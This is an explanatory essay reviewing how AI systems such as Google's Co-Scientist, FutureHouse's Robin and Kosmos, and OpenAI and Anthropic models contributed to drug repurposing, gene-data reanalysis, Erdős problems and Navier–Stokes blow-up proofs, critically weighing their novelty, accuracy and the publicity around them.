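None of this shows that the drugs help people with leukaemia. Cell lines have adapted to the laboratory and lack the bone marrow and immune system that surround a real cancer. Nature Asia reports that the *Nature* paper calls for rigorous preclinical and clinical assessment of the treatments.

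### Liver scarring

In liver fibrosis, repeated injury leaves scar tissue that gradually replaces healthy liver. The disease kills around a million people a year, and doctors have few treatments beyond treating the cause of the injury. Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford University, worked with Google to test Co-Scientist. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes the test in detail.

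Peltz had already narrowed the question. He told Dolan (2025), in *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, that the team used one carefully prepared prompt and one response. In the prompt, the team asked about epigenomic changes, which affect how cells use their genes without altering the DNA sequence, and specified the laboratory's own test system. Co-Scientist proposed three kinds of protein to block. For comparison, Peltz chose two other epigenomic targets from the literature.

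The team tested drugs against all five in organoids, tiny clumps of human liver tissue grown from stem cells. They had engineered the cells to glow when they make collagen, the main protein in scar tissue. They added each drug together with TGFβ, a signalling protein that triggers scarring, and measured the glow over the following days.

| Target | Chosen by | Drugs tested | Less scarring in organoids |
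|---|---|---|---|
| Histone deacetylases (HDACs) | Co-Scientist | Vorinostat | Yes |
| BRD4 | Co-Scientist | JQ1, I-BET762, ZEN-3694 | Yes, with all three |
| DNMT1 | Co-Scientist | GSK3685032 | No, and toxic to the cells |
| EZH2 | Peltz | GSK126 | No |
| SMARCA2/4 | Peltz | PFI-3 | No |

Two of the system's three targets worked and neither of Peltz's two did, but the comparison is weak. If exactly two of the five targets work, a random pick of three would include both 30% of the time. Peltz is also just one scientist, and the team tested each of his targets with only one drug.

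EZH2 may have been a reasonable choice. Peltz picked it because EZH2 inhibitors had reduced liver scarring in two mouse models. Either mice are a poor guide to human livers, which is quite possible, or the organoids lack something that matters. For example, they contain no immune cells, which play a large part in liver disease. If tests in organoids can give false negatives, they can presumably give false positives too, so the same doubt applies to vorinostat.

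Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) gives the study's most quoted number, reporting that vorinostat blocked 91% of "a damage response that can drive liver scarring". The figure comes from Guan and colleagues' measurements of how tightly the cells pack their DNA, which affects which genes are active. TGFβ changed the packing around 636 genes, and vorinostat cut that number by 91%, to about 57. The BRD4 inhibitor cut it by only 43% and still prevented scarring, so the percentage is a poor measure of how well a drug works.

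A more important limitation is that the organoids received the drugs at the same time as the trigger. The experiment shows that vorinostat can prevent scarring, but patients usually already have scars when they see a doctor. Peltz told Dolan that the laboratory was testing whether the drug reduces established fibrosis, and was discussing a possible trial with drug companies. Vorinostat is an approved cancer drug with a known safety record, which would make a trial easier to start, though people with liver disease might have to take it for much longer than cancer patients do.

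Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine describes Co-Scientist and Robin as signs of "a laboratory discovery cycle with AI involved in every step", in a commentary quoted by Clinical Laboratory International. That overstates what Co-Scientist did in this study. It chose targets and recommended ways to measure the drugs' effects, including the DNA-packing test, but people grew the organoids, ran the experiments and interpreted the results. Twelve of the study's 21 authors work for Google's parent company, Alphabet.

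### Whether vorinostat was a new idea

Guan and colleagues write that nobody had considered vorinostat as a treatment for liver fibrosis, but in their next sentence they cite three earlier experiments with it. In 2014 a team reported that vorinostat reduced fibrosis in rodents. In 2015 another found that it suppressed the activation of hepatic stellate cells, which turn into the liver's scar-producing cells. A third team reported in 2019 that it reduced liver injury in rodents.

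Peltz had checked the drug's novelty by searching PubMed, a database of medical papers. It listed more than 180,000 papers on liver fibrosis, of which seven mentioned vorinostat. Four of the seven were about something else and one only listed the drug in a table, leaving two that had tested it. That is one fewer than the three experiments in the paper, perhaps because Peltz did not count the one on liver injury.

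The system therefore retrieved a neglected finding, already supported by animal experiments, rather than linking two separate literatures. ArnoldIT's *Google AI* (2025) repeats the technology writer David Gerard's complaint that people had already studied these drugs for liver fibrosis. He is right about this, and the complaint also applies to BRD4, since researchers at the Salk Institute reported in 2015 that JQ1 reduces liver scarring in mice.

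But retrieval can be useful. Peltz was writing a grant application on this subject when the answer arrived, and it surprised him. Most specialists don't read 180,000 papers, and the two targets Peltz picked were more prominent in the literature. Swanson's paper on magnesium and migraine similarly drew attention to Vosgerau's forgotten 1973 report. The evidence for vorinostat was stronger than the evidence for magnesium because it included controlled experiments, and the organoid study added evidence from human tissue.

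### The phage problem

The third test was about phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a head, which is a protein shell around its DNA, and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. A tail fits only certain bacteria, so most phages infect a single species or a few of its strains.

José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London study pieces of DNA that sit in bacterial chromosomes and use phages to move to new hosts. One family, the cf-PICIs, carries genes for its own heads but not tails. The group had found nearly identical cf-PICIs in different species. One appeared in seven, including *E. coli* and *Klebsiella pneumoniae*. This was puzzling because cf-PICIs depend on phages, which seldom cross between species.

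Their experiments showed that the heads can leave the cell without a tail and attach to tails from phages that infect other species. Since the tail determines which bacteria the particle can enter, one piece of DNA can reach many hosts. The group named this "tail piracy". It matters for medicine because such elements help bacteria to share genes, including genes for antibiotic resistance. (The BBC's *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years* describes the bacteria themselves as acquiring the tails, which is wrong.)

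According to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), Penadés and Costa had held back their results because of a pending patent when they gave Co-Scientist only the research question, an introduction and a list of references. Two days later the system returned a ranked list of hypotheses. The first was that cf-PICI heads can attach to tails from a wide range of phages. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues report in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (2025) that this matched the mechanism they had confirmed.

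The secrecy makes the test cleaner than time-slicing in one respect, because there was no later paper for the model to remember.

### What was in print by 2023

An earlier paper had supplied much of the answer. In *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* (January 2023), Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues reported that cf-PICIs make their own heads and take only tails from phages. Penadés co-wrote the paper, which was among the material the system received. *PICI thieves* (2023), a commentary by other scientists in the same issue of the journal, also described the theft of tails.

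The remaining inference is short. A cf-PICI needs only a tail from a phage, and the tail determines the host, so a cf-PICI that could use tails from many phages could enter many hosts. This conclusion had not been published, though its premises had. At the time of the 2023 paper, Penadés and colleagues thought that cf-PICI heads could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later learned that the heads can also pick up loose tails outside the cell.

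The test became famous for comparing Co-Scientist with human work that, according to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, took most of a decade. But the system started with the published results of most of that work, including the 2023 paper and the discovery that cf-PICIs take their tails from phages. A fair comparison would count the group's time only from January 2023, at most about two years before Google announced the result. The group spent that time both finding the idea and running experiments, which would still have been necessary if Co-Scientist had supplied the hypothesis.

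The same problem affects the claim, relayed by ArnoldIT, that having the hypothesis at the start would have saved the team years. The literature did not contain the premises until the group's own experiments had shown how cf-PICIs work, so the system could not have drawn the conclusion before then.

### Whether it was a discovery

Penadés told New Scientist that "everything was already published, but in different bits," and that the system had put them together. For critics, this is a reason not to be impressed. Gerard objects that the BBC did not mention the 2023 paper when it reported that nobody had published the hypothesis. In *Sparks of original thought*, an online discussion, one commenter argues that the system was "synthesising/interpolating" from what it had been given rather than producing something fully new.

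The critics are right that the publicity exaggerated what the system did. The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, which introduces a podcast interview with Penadés and Costa, says that the system reached the hypothesis "entirely on its own". But it had a question from people who already knew the answer, and a paper whose title says that these elements steal phage tails. Most readers of the early coverage would have imagined a much larger advance on existing work.

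However, the purpose of literature synthesis is to combine published findings, so it is odd to object that the system did only that. The tail piracy hypothesis would count as undiscovered public knowledge in Swanson's sense, except that the Imperial group had already discovered it privately. The step was also less obvious than it looks in hindsight, because the people who knew the subject best had assumed something that ruled it out. Maria Liakata, who studies language processing at Queen Mary University of London, takes a similar middle position in Horizons, finding it unsurprising that an AI can create new knowledge by combining what exists but calling the study "more of a showcase paper".

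The assumption that the tails had to come from the same cell had held up the experts. The system may have checked this assumption and found that the evidence did not require it, or it may have overlooked the assumption and been lucky that it was false. Dolan's description of the hypothesis, that the heads can use many kinds of tail, fits either explanation. On a problem where the experts' assumption is correct, a system that overlooked it would confidently propose something impossible.

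Gottweis and colleagues put the question to several other language models, and none produced the right hypothesis, according to Dolan. This is some evidence that the task was not trivial. If all the systems had the same papers, the 2023 paper did not simply state the answer. But one question is a poor basis for ranking systems, and success could also depend on how much searching each system could do.

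The introduction and reference list are a further concern. If the researchers wrote them for the unpublished paper, they already knew the answer when they framed the problem and decided which earlier work was relevant. Developers of some older programs gave themselves similar help in tests on Swanson's fish oil link. In a stricter test, a scientist who did not know the answer would write the prompt, and the system would search the whole literature for the papers it needed.

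Penadés said that the system's other four suggestions all made sense, and that the group had never thought of one of them and had begun working on it. That suggestion may be the most interesting output. Nobody could have steered the system towards it, because nobody knew whether it was right. If experiments confirm it, it will be much better evidence that the system can find something new than the tail piracy result is.

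## FutureHouse's Robin and Kosmos

Robin, which the non-profit FutureHouse built in 2025, reads the literature, proposes drugs for people to test, analyses their data and then proposes more drugs. Co-Scientist does not analyse experiments, so researchers have to work out for themselves what a result means for its hypotheses.

Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) justify Robin by pointing to drugs whose second use went unnoticed for years. Dabrafenib, for example, treats some cancers by blocking the enzyme BRAF, and its action was well understood by 2010. A 2008 paper had reported that a signal further along the same pathway kills sensory cells in the damaged inner ear. Together these findings form a typical ABC chain, suggesting that dabrafenib might protect hearing. Researchers did not report the effect in mice until 2020, and they found it by screening large numbers of drugs rather than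 by reading the literature.

### The first round

FutureHouse gave Robin the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration. It is the more common form of a condition that destroys central vision, and it has few treatments. The retinal pigment epithelium (RPE), a layer of cells behind the eye's light-sensing cells, swallows and digests the worn-out tips that the light-sensing cells shed, a process called phagocytosis.

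Robin started with 151 papers and listed ten possible mechanisms of the disease, each with a laboratory test. A language model compared the mechanisms in pairs, and the top-ranked one was that RPE cells swallow too little. Robin then reviewed about 400 papers on this swallowing, called phagocytosis, and on existing treatments, and proposed 30 drugs that might increase it. To rank the drugs, the same model compared 300 of the 435 possible pairs.

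FutureHouse had written the judge's instructions to match human experts' preferences, and on average 7.25 of the judge's top ten drugs were also in the experts' top ten. When shown the same pair again, the judge made the same choice 88% of the time, compared with 61% for the experts. But neither figure measures whether the drugs work, and a judge that copies experts will share their mistakes.

Researchers tested the top five candidates on a standard line of human RPE cells. They gave the cells each drug, added particles that glow once a cell has swallowed them, and measured the glow three hours later. Robin had suggested using the tips of light-sensing cells, but the researchers used particles of *E. coli* bacteria because they were easier to get. RPE cells may not treat bacteria the same way as the tips they normally swallow.

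Finch, the part of Robin that analyses data, found that the compound Y-27632 increased phagocytosis, and a human analysis gave the same result. Y-27632 blocks rho kinase (ROCK), an enzyme that helps control the cell's internal skeleton. Another of the five, the protein MFGE8, appears elsewhere in the preprint as a positive control, meaning a substance the researchers already expected to work.

FutureHouse's accounts disagree about how many candidates the researchers tested. The preprint gives five for the first round and ten for the second, but its list of doses covers 20 treatments. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) gives ten for the first round, which would explain the five extra treatments. If Y-27632 is the only success, the hit rate in cell tests for candidates chosen by reading alone was either 1 in 5 or 1 in 10.

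### The second round

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| What Robin had to work with | Published papers | Published papers and the first results |
| Candidates tested | 5 or 10 | 10 |
| Leading success | Y-27632 | Ripasudil |

Once it had the first results, Robin proposed more drugs, and the researchers tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan use to treat glaucoma.

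The data did not clearly improve the hit rate. With ripasudil as the only success, the second round's rate was 1 in 10. FutureHouse's 2026 update also highlights KL001, an experimental compound that acts on the cells' daily clock. Even if KL001 was part of the second round and counts as a success, a rate of 2 in 10 could be due to chance.

The data showed which class of drug to pursue. Once one ROCK inhibitor has worked, others become much more likely to work, just as dexamethasone's success against COVID-19 made other steroids more promising. This inference is modest but useful, because Y-27632 is a laboratory chemical, while ripasudil already has a safety record in the eye.

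It is less clear that ripasudil is stronger than Y-27632. Ghareeb and colleagues used ripasudil at 100 micromolar and Y-27632 at 20, so the difference could reflect the dose. They acknowledge that a definitive comparison would need more doses and longer treatment.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. Finch calculated that ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, whereas a person who analysed the same data got 1.75-fold. The person also subtracted a background signal, but it was too small to explain the fourfold gap. Clinical Laboratory International's *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug* (2026) reports that the *Nature* version gives 1.89-fold. Finch's error did no harm here because both analyses found an increase, but in a system that chooses its next experiments from its own analysis, a similar error could misdirect a whole round of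 experiments.

The *Nature* paper estimates that Robin reduces the intellectual work of one cycle from 872–937 hours to less than two. The estimate excludes laboratory time, and Robin does not shorten the week that RPE cells need to mature after filling the dish before anyone can test a drug on them.

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes the loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal". That description fits Robin's two rounds on one disease. To measure how much the first-round results helped, FutureHouse would have needed to ask Robin for another second-round list without showing it those results, and then test both second-round lists.

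The evidence for ripasudil also comes entirely from cells. The 2026 update adds a test in RPE stem cells taken from people, which are more like the cells in a real eye than a laboratory cell line is. But even if ripasudil makes cells in a living eye swallow more material, only a trial can show whether patients keep their sight for longer.

### What gene activity revealed

After the first round, Robin also recommended RNA sequencing, which measures how active each gene is, to find out how Y-27632 works. Earlier papers had explained the drug's effect through the cell's internal skeleton, which it rearranges by changing how existing proteins behave. The sequencing showed that the drug also quickly changes gene activity. The most interesting change was in ABCA1, which became three times as active. This gene encodes a protein that pumps cholesterol and other fats out of the cell.

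The existing literature could explain why an increase in ABCA1 might matter. A related pump, ABCA4, was already a target for treating macular disease, and so was apolipoprotein E, which picks up the fats that ABCA1 pumps out. But the finding that Y-27632 raises ABCA1 in RPE cells came from the experiment, and none of the earlier work that Ghareeb and colleagues cite shows it.

The link still has two possible explanations. Y-27632 might increase ABCA1 directly, or cells that swallow more might need more pumps to clear the extra fat. Ghareeb and colleagues say further work must establish whether other things that increase phagocytosis also increase ABCA1. They would also need to block ABCA1 to find out whether the pump contributes to any benefit. They sequenced cells treated with Y-27632, so the result may not apply to ripasudil.

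### Whether ripasudil was a new idea

The preprint's abstract states that nobody had proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration. Its discussion claims more narrowly that Robin was the first to propose ROCK inhibitors for the dry form based on their effect on phagocytosis. Other researchers had already suggested these drugs for the wet form, in which abnormal blood vessels grow and leak beneath the retina. A 2015 study tested one in an animal model of the wet form, and a 2017 review by Yamaguchi and colleagues discussed ROCK as a target in retinal diseases.

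The distinction between wet and dry disease is reasonable. The two forms share early changes in the RPE but diverge later, and a drug that stops blood vessels from growing may not help people who have no abnormal vessels.

The phagocytosis argument was mostly in print too. In 2018 Inana and colleagues reported that RPE cells carry out less phagocytosis in macular degeneration, and in 2021 Mao and Finnemann reported that blocking ROCK restores phagocytosis in RPE cells that lack an important receptor. Both findings are in the papers' titles. Ghareeb and colleagues traced Robin's suggestion to a single paper on Y-27632 and phagocytosis, citing a 2023 article about phagocytosis in age-related macular degeneration. The drug, the process and the disease had therefore already appeared together in one article, so Robin did not have to connect separate literatures as Swanson did with fish oil and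 Raynaud's.

Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, says in Tran's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that anyone in the field would have recognised the hypothesis as meaningful. FutureHouse replied that the idea would have been very hard to reach without its agents, but conceded that it was not a bold leap. Olivier Elemento's commentary in *Nature*, as summarised by Clinical Laboratory International, similarly finds that the successful hypotheses from both Robin and Co-Scientist largely recombine known facts.

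Kording is closer to the truth. The published evidence doesn't support the claim that Robin's idea was hard to find. Robin may well have done something useful anyway, since an idea can be easy to recognise and still go untested.

Robin's proposals for ten other diseases give more reason for doubt, because some of them are sensible but not new. FutureHouse told Robin to propose drugs that nobody had tested for the disease in question. Yet the list for glaucoma includes ripasudil itself and starts with netarsudil, a ROCK inhibitor that American doctors have prescribed for glaucoma since 2018. The list for a fatty liver disease starts with resmetirom, which the FDA had approved for that disease in 2024. The second drug on the list for Friedreich's ataxia, an inherited nerve disease, is omaveloxolone, which was already an approved treatment for it.

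The ranking probably makes this worse, because FutureHouse told the judge to give the highest priority to the strength of existing evidence, especially from clinical trials. The drugs with the best evidence for a disease are usually the ones doctors already use or companies are already testing.

### Kosmos and data that already exist

Robin's speed is limited by how fast people can run experiments. Kosmos avoids this wait by using existing data. Edison Scientific, a FutureHouse spinout, released it in November 2025. A scientist supplies a question and a dataset, and Kosmos spends up to 12 hours alternating between searching the literature and writing code to analyse the data. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that the system reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code in an average run.

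This kind of reanalysis falls between reading and experiment. Scientists publish the results they were looking for, but their data may also contain answers to questions they never asked. A new analysis can show that a hypothesis is wrong, which reading often cannot do, but it can only use what somebody chose to measure.

The strongest example concerns the entorhinal cortex, one of the first parts of the brain that Alzheimer's disease damages. Kosmos received data on gene activity in the brains of mice aged 6 to 28 months and looked for reasons neurons there are so vulnerable. It found that the gene *Atp10a* becomes less active in these neurons with age. The gene makes a flippase, an enzyme that keeps certain fats on the inner side of the cell's membrane.

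Kosmos then checked whether other flippases made up for the loss, and found that nine others had declined too. Without flippases, a fat that acts as an "eat me" signal can end up on the outside of the cell, where the brain's immune cells detect it. Kosmos found that the immune cells' genes for swallowing other cells had become more active, as expected if this signal were exposed.

The researchers who collected the data had not noticed the pattern. Mitchener and colleagues also found it, though weaker, in another group's mouse data and saw a similar trend in people with Alzheimer's. The hypothesis has much stronger support than a plausible link from reading, because its predictions held in separate datasets. But gene activity cannot show whether the fat reaches the outside of the neurons or whether immune cells eat them. Edison Scientific was starting laboratory tests of the idea when it announced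 the system.

Another run reached the limits of its data sooner. From chemical measurements of chilled mouse brains, Kosmos concluded that the cells were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA, as had the researchers who made the measurements. It then tried to rule out that the cells were making new ones, which would require measuring how fast the chemicals were being converted. The dataset contained only their levels at one moment, so further analysis could not have settled the question.

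Mitchener and colleagues present seven discoveries, three of which reproduce findings that people had already made. They count the other four as new contributions, including the one on flippases.

### How often Kosmos is right

To measure accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to check them without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The paper reports percentages for each type of statement, and only one set of whole-number counts matches them.

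| Type of statement | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| From data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| From the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Synthesis is the least accurate by a wide margin. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is wide, from about 34% to 80%. But if synthesis were as accurate as the rest, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

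Some of the errors probably come from the material that Kosmos combines. If a synthesis needs one correct statement from the data and one from the literature, and their errors are independent, both will be correct about 70% of the time. The observed 58% is lower, which suggests that Kosmos also makes errors in its reasoning, but 19 statements are too few to be sure.

In its work on scarring of the heart muscle, Kosmos followed a good analysis with a doubtful explanation. Using public genetic data and methods that its users specified, it found that people whose genes give them more of a protein called SOD2 tend to have less scarring. Kosmos and a human analysis of the same data each identified 32 proteins, 31 of which were the same. Kosmos then suggested that a genetic variant affects SOD2 by disrupting the site where a small RNA molecule attaches, but current databases list no predicted site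 at that position.

Mitchener and colleagues attribute the low accuracy of synthesis to Kosmos's tendency to confuse statistical significance with scientific importance. In a run on type 2 diabetes, for example, Kosmos looked for proteins that might control five genes near a protective variant. It searched several databases for 12 candidate proteins and found one match with a p-value of 0.042. Kosmos included the match in its proposed mechanism, although a search that broad can easily produce one such result by chance. Other data support a role for one of the five genes, so the general idea may still be right.

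The 58% is the most relevant figure for literature synthesis. Correct summaries and calculations give a reader reliable material, but a new hypothesis comes from what the system infers by combining them. A single discovery in a Kosmos report contains about 25 claims, so at the overall accuracy of 79.4% about five of them will be wrong. Mitchener and colleagues know of no reliable way to find the wrong ones automatically, so experts have to do it.

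That checking also complicates Edison Scientific's claims about speed. Seven scientists who tried Kosmos estimated that one run did work that would have taken them an average of 6.1 months. A separate calculation, at 15 minutes per paper and two hours per analysis, comes to about four months. But a good scientist would not read 1,500 papers to answer most questions. Rodriques and Hinks (2025) admit in *Kosmos*, the company's announcement, that the system often goes down "rabbit holes" and that they often run it several times on the same question. The months of work attributed to a run therefore include unnecessary work.

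### Results from 2026

In May 2026 Edison Scientific described a rebuilt Kosmos that discusses the work with its users as it proceeds, whereas the original took one instruction and ran alone. *How We Built Kosmos* (White, Skarlinski and colleagues, 2026) reports that several drug companies now use the system, but gives no new accuracy figures.

In August, a harder test of reanalysis, *BixBench3* (Koch, 2026), gave AI agents the raw data from published biological studies, a research question and guidance on methods, and asked them to carry out the whole analysis. The 13 models scored between 0.00 and 0.48 across 20 tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scoring highest. The average score was 0.36 on datasets smaller than 100 gigabytes and 0.10 on larger ones. Edison Scientific's *Benchmarks* page listed 20 models by mid-October, so the best score may have risen since.

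These scores are much lower than the 85.5% accuracy of Kosmos's data analysis, but the tasks are very different. The original Kosmos could handle only about 5 gigabytes of data and did best when scientists had already cleaned and labelled it. In BixBench3 the agents had to prepare the data themselves, and an early mistake can make all the later results wrong. Archives hold much raw data that nobody has prepared for reuse, and as of August even the best agents could not reliably analyse it without help.

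## Mathematics and theory, where no experiment is needed

About a fifth of the claims in a Kosmos report are wrong, and an expert has to find them. In mathematics, a computer can instead check every step of a proof that is written out in enough detail, and a proof that passes needs no experiment to confirm it.

Mathematics also needs no new data. A theorem follows from axioms and definitions that are already in print, so in a loose sense every unproved theorem is undiscovered public knowledge. Proofs differ in how much of the argument others have already published. An AI system may find a complete solution that everyone had overlooked, combine known theorems in a new way, or invent a method.

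### Retrieval and proof in the Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a website that lists them, marking a problem "open" if he knows of no solution. In October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about an open problem, and it gave a reference to a published solution. According to Scientific American, Sawhney and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11. An OpenAI executive announced that the model had solved these problems itself, but withdrew the claim after Bloom objected.

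An ordinary search easily misses such solutions because the papers may never mention Erdős. Google's Gemini found that an offhand remark in a 1981 paper had inadvertently solved problem 1089.

By early 2026, AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column, mostly through literature search. In many other cases, models pieced together existing theorems, often in conversation with mathematicians, according to a passage of the same article quoted by Human Progress. In at least two cases, a model produced an original proof with little human input. *Terence Tao on AI Milestone*, cod1r's digest of remarks by the University of California, Los Angeles mathematician, reports that AI tools solved problem number 728 more or less on their own. Nobody had found an earlier solution to it.

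Tao keeps a public list of such results but warns against reading too much into them, The Decoder reports. The problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, and many of the easier ones stayed open for 50 years because nobody had seriously tried them. Several times, an AI system "solved" a problem and somebody then found the solution in an old paper.

Later results are harder to dismiss. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows barely faster than *n*. Aaronson, in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, calls this one of the central open problems of its field. An OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026. A GPT model also solved Erdős problem 1196, which is about sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. People had begun by translating the question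 into probability theory. The model solved it in its original form, and its proof revealed a link to probability that others had not seen.

A list of successes doesn't show how often attempts fail, though. When OpenAI published solutions to ten long-standing problems in August 2026, it said each had cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) noted that it did not disclose how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, therefore fixed a list of problems in advance. From the open problems on his website, which numbered 652 in August 2026, Bloom picked 68 for their interest and difficulty. Five AI models tried all 68 without human help, with a budget of $300 per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four models solved none.

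The score might well rise with a bigger budget. It is still a useful corrective to the headlines, because most of the Erdős problems that experts consider interesting could not be solved on that budget.

### Proof checking in place of experiment

Adamczewski and Bloom accepted only proofs written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A proof in Lean starts from axioms and results that Lean has already verified, and every step has to follow by a fixed rule. If a step doesn't follow, Lean returns an error, and the AI system can revise it and try again. By contrast, Co-Scientist relied only on a language model to judge its hypotheses, and Robin got feedback only after people had grown cells.

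Cheap and reliable checking makes a low success rate affordable. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 attempts at a problem succeeds. A laboratory that can test eight ideas a year would wait 125 years, on average, for a success. A system that makes 5,000 independent attempts in a week has a 99% chance of at least one, and Lean rejects the failures. Real attempts aren't independent, because copies of one model tend to get stuck in the same places, but the advantage over laboratory science is still enormous. (Research on AI itself gets only part of this advantage, because many of its ideas need a test on a trained model.)

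Lean cannot detect that somebody has proved the wrong statement. A person still has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians had in mind, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out. Lean also doesn't show whether an unfinished proof is on a promising track, so the system needs another source of ideas, many of which come from the literature.

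### The forced Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow. For about 90 years mathematicians had asked whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time, called blow-up. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer. One can win by proving that flows with no outside force always stay smooth, or by constructing a flow that blows up. The constructed flow may include an outside force if that force is smooth, meaning it can be differentiated any number of times.

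Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to construct blow-ups with an outside force. *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (Tao, 2026) explains their strategy, which is to start with a smooth flow and add a small correction with much finer ripples. Tao (2026) writes in a post on the same work that the existing flow amplifies the ripples exponentially, so that just before the blow-up they dominate the flow and can amplify a still finer set. Infinitely many layers add up to a singularity.

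Each layer also requires a small change to the force, and the method did not guarantee that the total force would be smooth. Differentiating a ripple of frequency *k* multiplies its size by about *k*. If the changes to the force shrink like 1/*k*², their first derivatives shrink like 1/*k*, but their second derivatives don't shrink at all. For the total force to be smooth, the changes have to shrink faster than every power of 1/*k*. *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026) reports that the pair's proof for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity (internal friction), guaranteed only one well-behaved derivative of the force.

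Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University spent most of a year extending this work with several AI models. By 15 August 2026 they had a blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth force, and a week later they had verified it in Lean. *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (2026), which treats a simpler equation for flow through porous material, shows how people and models can divide such work. The team had Anthropic's model Claude identify the key elements of the published proof and reproduce the argument. Claude's first version of the new result was overly complicated and stayed close to the original. The mathematicians simplified it with their own ideas, some inspired by a separate literature on a technique called convex integration.

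On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations themselves can blow up under a smooth force, a result that satisfies the Clay Institute's rules. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents, running on an unreleased model, found the proof in 88 hours. Writing it in Lean and verifying it took another 17 hours. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the computing cost several million dollars.

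OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* starts from the observation that any flow satisfies the equations if one defines the force as whatever produces it. The hard part is finding a flow whose speed becomes infinite while that force stays smooth. The agents found a vortex that narrows as it speeds up. Whenever the time left before the blow-up falls by a factor of a million, the core's radius shrinks roughly a thousandfold and its speed grows roughly a thousandfold. The core's volume falls about a billionfold, so its kinetic energy decreases even though its speed grows without limit.

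By itself, this vortex would need an infinite force in a ring around the core. The agents cancelled the infinite part by adding small pulses there, which draw energy from the vortex and move momentum to where it is missing. Much of this had already been published. OpenAI credits Daneri and Székelyhidi with using oscillations to produce a desired stress in a fluid, and several others with results on how waves grow in rotating or sheared flows. This vortex, and the proof that pulses can cancel its infinite force and leave a smooth force, appear to be new.

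### Whose method it was

Quanta Magazine writes that both teams relied heavily on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, but OpenAI's account of previous work does not mention them. Live Science reports that Buckmaster was suspicious as soon as he heard that OpenAI's proof used a force, because almost nobody else was trying that approach. He had also been putting his drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

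OpenAI says that it began on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the Clay Institute's problems, and that it saw none of the pair's work. It assigned separate groups of agents to the versions with and without a force. It said that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out.

The two proofs differ enough that OpenAI's agents could have found theirs without copying. Alpöge and Buckmaster use an infinite cascade of layers, while the agents use one shrinking vortex surrounded by pulses. But both proofs rely on a background flow to amplify small oscillations, and both solve the version of the problem with a force, which earlier work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had made look achievable. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official statement of the problem, called Córdoba and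 Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. Their papers were public, so the agents could have read them. If they did, they were doing ordinary literature synthesis, and OpenAI owed the two mathematicians a citation.

### Blow-up without a force, and the Riemann hypothesis

Many specialists thought OpenAI had answered the less interesting question. In Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago says the Clay problem is settled but the main problem remains open. Three other mathematicians had just proved that OpenAI's method cannot produce a blow-up without an outside force.

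Alpöge and Buckmaster produced one by another route on 20 November, again with heavy use of AI. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes this route as one of those that experts expected to work. A computer first constructs a flow that nearly satisfies the equations and repeats its shape at ever smaller scales. A separate argument then proves that an exact solution lies close to the approximate one. Jiajie Chen and Thomas Hou had already used a similar combination to prove blow-up for the Euler equations inside a cylinder. The plan was therefore already public, and the new work was carrying it out.

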